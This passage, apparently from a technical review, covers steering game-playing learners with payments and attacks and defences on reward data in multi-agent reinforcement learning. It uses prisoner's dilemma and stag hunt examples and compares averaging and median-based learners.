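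A greedy player looks ordinary until the payment passes its threshold, so the designer has to test high payments deliberately. The trained exploration strategy identified the players' types with nearly 100 per cent accuracy after 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. Because the players' types were independent, the designer could track each player's likely type separately instead of considering all 59,049 groups.

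Over 500 steps, the designer did almost as well as one who knew the types from the start. A designer who spent the first 30 steps on random payments ended much further from the goal. Huang and colleagues based this second designer on an earlier method by Canyakmaz and colleagues, which they had to adapt, so the test mainly compares ways of exploring. The test covered only three of the possible groups.

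Huang and colleagues also steered players in matching pennies, this time with a known learning rule. The players circled the equilibrium without payments, as exponential weights does, but their actual policies moved to it with payments.

### Neural-network players

Another experiment used two players controlled by neural networks with thousands of parameters and trained by proximal policy optimization. The players moved around a three-by-three grid, which they saw as an image, with a stag in one corner and hares in another. Reaching the stag together earned each player 0.25, and reaching the hares earned 0.2 alone or 0.1 together. These are the stag hunt payoffs above divided by 20.

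The designer could not see the networks, only 256 recent episodes of play at each step. A second neural network used these episodes to set eight payments, which depended on who had reached which animal. The players learned to go for the hares when there were no payments, but the payments led them to learn to hunt the stag together, on average over five separately trained steering strategies.

This designer trained on simulated players that learned in the same way as the ones it later steered, so it did not face an unknown learning rule. Each training run took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. For players whose learning is too complex to capture in a short list of candidate rules, Huang and colleagues suggest using neural networks to model the rule as well. They expect their exploration method to be inefficient in that case, and the alternatives they propose have no guarantees. None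 of these three papers tests payments on players controlled by language models.

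## Learning an equilibrium from partly corrupted data

Wu and colleagues knew of no defence against their 2023 offline attack and suggested looking for one in robust statistics. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. It assumes an attacker who inspects the whole dataset and replaces a share ε of the records with anything, including false states and actions as well as rewards.

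The learner looks for a pair of strategies, π for the first player and ν for the second, with a small gap:

$$\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\nu)-\min_{\nu'}V(\pi,\nu')$$

V is the first player's expected total reward in the true game. The gap adds up what each player could gain by deviating alone, so it is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. If Nika and colleagues can guarantee a gap below some bound, an attacker cannot install any target whose gap in the true game is larger. (*Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "robust" in another sense, for players who prepare for the worst plausible transitions when nobody has altered the records.)

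### How the learner resists false records

Suppose 100 records list 2 years in prison for joint silence, and an attacker changes 20 of them to 5 years. The average rises to 2.6, but the median is still 2. Nika and colleagues need more elaborate estimators than the median because their rewards are noisy and they describe each joint action by d known features, which lets them estimate many entries together. An ordinary payoff table has one feature per entry, so d is 9 for rock-paper-scissors.

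Their algorithm works backwards from the last period. In each period, it does the following:

1. It estimates the Q values with a robust form of regression, once pessimistically and once optimistically for the first player.
2. Where the data are thin, it lowers the first estimate and raises the second to allow for both chance and corruption.
3. It solves the stage game for each estimate. It keeps the first player's strategy from the low one and the second player's from the high one, so each player prepares for the case that is worse for them.

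The resulting gap has one part that shrinks as the dataset grows and one that does not. The table shows the second part, without constants and logarithms, for games of H periods:

| Coverage | What the attacker can change | Error from corruption |
|---|---|---|
| All joint actions, after the attack | Anything in a share ε of records | $H^2d\,\varepsilon$ |
| Equilibrium and single deviations, after the attack | Only rewards and next states | $H^2d\,\varepsilon$ |
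| Equilibrium and single deviations, before the attack | Anything in a share ε of records | $H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |
| The same, with a minimum length for feature vectors | Anything in a share ε of records | $H^2d^{3}\,\varepsilon$ |

To learn an equilibrium, the learner needs records of play at the equilibrium and of play where one player deviates from it, because it must know what each player would get by deviating. An attacker who fakes an equilibrium needs the same kinds of records for its target.

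The third row is harder for the learner because the attacker can overwrite the records that provide the coverage. In rock-paper-scissors with 1 per cent of records corrupted, the first row gives an error of 0.09 and the third gives 2.7, which is more than the difference between winning and losing. With 0.01 per cent corrupted, the third row gives an error of 0.27 and the fourth gives 0.07. The fourth row's extra condition always holds in an ordinary payoff table.

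With the weaker coverage, the learner also has to know ε or an upper limit on it. Nika and colleagues show that without this knowledge, any algorithm that learns correctly from clean data can fail badly under any positive amount of corruption. Such an algorithm has to use entries that make up only a tiny share of a very large dataset, and an attacker can fabricate that share. Nika and colleagues state that their algorithm for full coverage works without knowing ε, but also that the estimator inside it requires ε.

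### Why some error is unavoidable

Suppose a game has four joint actions, each appearing in a quarter of the records. The second player, who wants the first player's reward to be low, chooses between two actions. One always gives the first player 0.5. The other gives 1 with a probability the learner must estimate from the data, and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who can change 5 per cent of all records can change a fifth of the records for this joint action and make a true probability of 0.4 look like 0.6. A learner who sees 0.6 cannot tell whether the data are clean. The second player should choose the uncertain action if the true probability is 0.4 and avoid it if it is 0.6. Any strategy, including a random one, loses at least 0.05 in one of these cases, and collecting more records doesn't help if the attacker can still change 5 per cent of them.

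With 100 equally common joint actions, the attacker could do the same by changing only 0.2 per cent of the dataset. Nika and colleagues use this idea to prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times

$$H\,d\,\varepsilon$$

The factor d appears because the rarest entry makes up at most 1/d of the records, and H appears because the players can face the same choice period after period. The first two rows of the table match this limit except for an extra factor of H.

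### More players and preference data

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* extends this approach to n players and general-sum games. The records contain no rewards. Each one compares two recorded runs of the game, τ and τ′, and states which run each player prefers. If $R_i$ is player i's total reward in a run, the player prefers τ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i(\tau)-R_i(\tau'))}}$$

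The attacker can replace a share ε of the comparisons. The learner first estimates the rewards, leaving out the comparisons that fit worst, then looks for the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap, summed over all players. With full coverage, the error from corruption grows almost in proportion to nε. If the data cover only an equilibrium and single deviations from it, the error grows as n√ε, and it is an open question whether any algorithm could do better.

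These summaries leave out some large factors. The full-coverage theorem includes a factor of $e^H$, which is about 22,000 for ten periods. Long runs can differ so much in total reward that players almost always prefer the better one, so their preferences give little information about how much better it is. The weaker-coverage bound grows as $n\,d^{3/4}$. In a table with one feature per joint action and two actions per player, going from two players to ten multiplies $n\,d^{3/4}$ by 320, not counting any change in coverage.

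The first two algorithms are also impractical because they compare every joint policy. A third is much faster but finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium. The paper reports no experiments with any of them.

A small gap also protects learners less in general-sum games. Joint silence and joint confession are both equilibria of the altered prisoners' table, so both have a gap of zero. An attacker can move the learners from silence to confession, adding 2 years to each prisoner's sentence, without violating the guarantee.

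### Few records or small changes

The defences limit the share of records an attacker can change, whereas Wu and colleagues' attacker can change every record and tries to keep the total change small. To see how much this matters, return to the dataset with 100 records of each joint action in the original prisoner's dilemma, where an attacker wants to make silence dominant by half a year. It can reach this goal by changing only records in which exactly one prisoner confessed, where the confessor serves 1 year and the silent prisoner 5. Here are three ways to change them:

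- **Small changes to all 200.** The confessor's sentence becomes 2.5 years and the silent prisoner's 3.5.
- **Swaps in 76.** The attacker exchanges the two sentences in 38 of the records where the first prisoner confessed and 38 of those where the second did.
- **Small changes to 102.** The attacker makes the first kind of change in 51 records of each type.

The result depends on whether the learners use averages or medians:

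| Attack | Share of records | Total change | Learners who average | Learners who use medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to all 200 | 50% | 600 years | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Swaps in 76 | 19% | 608 years | Stay silent | Confess |
| Small changes to 102 | 26% | 306 years | Confess | Stay silent |

An attacker who can change at most 20 per cent of the records can only make the swaps, which fail against medians. If the limit is instead a total change of 400 years in the prison sentences, only the third attack is possible, and it fails against averages. Medians therefore protect against an attacker who can change few records, but a successful attack on them needs only half as much total change.

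Collecting more data also helps only if the attacker is limited in the total change they can make. An attack would require more total change, but the swaps would still affect 19 per cent of the records.

### Corruption during play

For repeated games, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, add up corruption over all rounds. They mainly consider players who depart from a prescribed learning algorithm. In a two-player zero-sum game, if the players' total departures are $C_x$ and $C_y$, the error in their average play is roughly

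$$\frac{C_x+C_y}{T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the number of actions. The algorithm doesn't need to know either total. A player's regret grows only with the square root of the opponent's departures but in direct proportion to its own, which gives each player a reason to follow the algorithm. Tsuchiya and colleagues extend the method to general-sum games and to false reports of rewards. For players whose total departures stay finite, *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) claims the first guarantee of convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

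These results are consistent with the redesigned prisoner's dilemma, where a total change proportional to √T is enough to keep both prisoners silent. That total counts only changes to the sentences they actually serve. In Tsuchiya and colleagues' setting, players see what every action would have earned. When both prisoners stay silent, each would see a sentence of 2.5 years for confessing alone instead of the original 1. If this counts as corruption, it adds 1.5 years per prisoner in every round, so the total grows in proportion to T.

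### Attack costs as guarantees

Defenders can also use a lower bound on the budget an attack needs to identify budgets that are too small for it to succeed. Wu and colleagues' bound based on dominance gaps can be used this way for learners that average the recorded rewards. For the 400 records, an attacker with a budget below 600 years cannot make joint silence dominant by half a year.

The guarantee covers one target, one margin and one kind of learner. It does not apply to learners who use medians, since 306 years is enough to fool them. It also requires the original data, because gaps calculated after a successful attack would all be zero, making the bound useless as a warning.

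An attacker can do other harm with much less corruption. Suppose it reduces the first prisoner's sentence from 5 years to 3.5 in the 100 records where he alone stayed silent. These changes total 150 years, a quarter of the guaranteed amount. Silence now looks half a year better for him if the second prisoner confesses, and confession is still dominant for the second. The only Nash equilibrium of the estimated game is for the first to stay silent and the second to confess. If they do this, the first prisoner actually serves 5 years, one more than if both had confessed.

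Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' test for a single learner also checks one target policy at a time. They extend it to sets of similar policies, but only if all the policies in a set can reach the same states. Otherwise, a defender must test each policy separately. Even the two-day prisoner's dilemma has 64 deterministic joint policies, because two prisoners each make a binary choice in three situations.

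### Telling a subsidy from a false reward

Wu and colleagues point out that a benevolent designer could use their method to coordinate players. Robust learners would resist that designer's edits as they resist an attacker's, because both could produce the same data.

Learners who use medians might even ignore a real subsidy. Suppose the authorities start taking 4 years off the sentence of any prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses, and 40 of the 100 records for each such case come from after the change. The average sentence for staying silent alone falls from 5 years to 3.4, so learners who use averages see that silence is now better if the other prisoner confesses. The median is still 5 years, so learners who use medians would both confess and serve 4 years, when either could have served 1 by staying silent.

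An attacker could produce the same records by falsifying 40 sentences in each case. The learners who use medians would then be right, because a prisoner who stayed silent alone would really serve 5 years. No estimator that uses only these records can give the right answer in both situations. Learners need other information, such as a public announcement of the subsidy or proof that the authorities have paid it. If they know when the rule changed, they can discard the older records. Without this information, learners who use medians won't respond to a subsidy until most of the records reflect it, and an attacker who can falsify most of the records will still mislead them.

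The same ambiguity applies to measuring regret during play. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) shows that false rewards raise a player's regret less if regret is calculated from the rewards the player saw, and the increase then grows only with the square root of the corruption. That measure is right for a player who really receives the subsidy, but a deceived player can have low regret by it simply because it has learned the attacker's game well.
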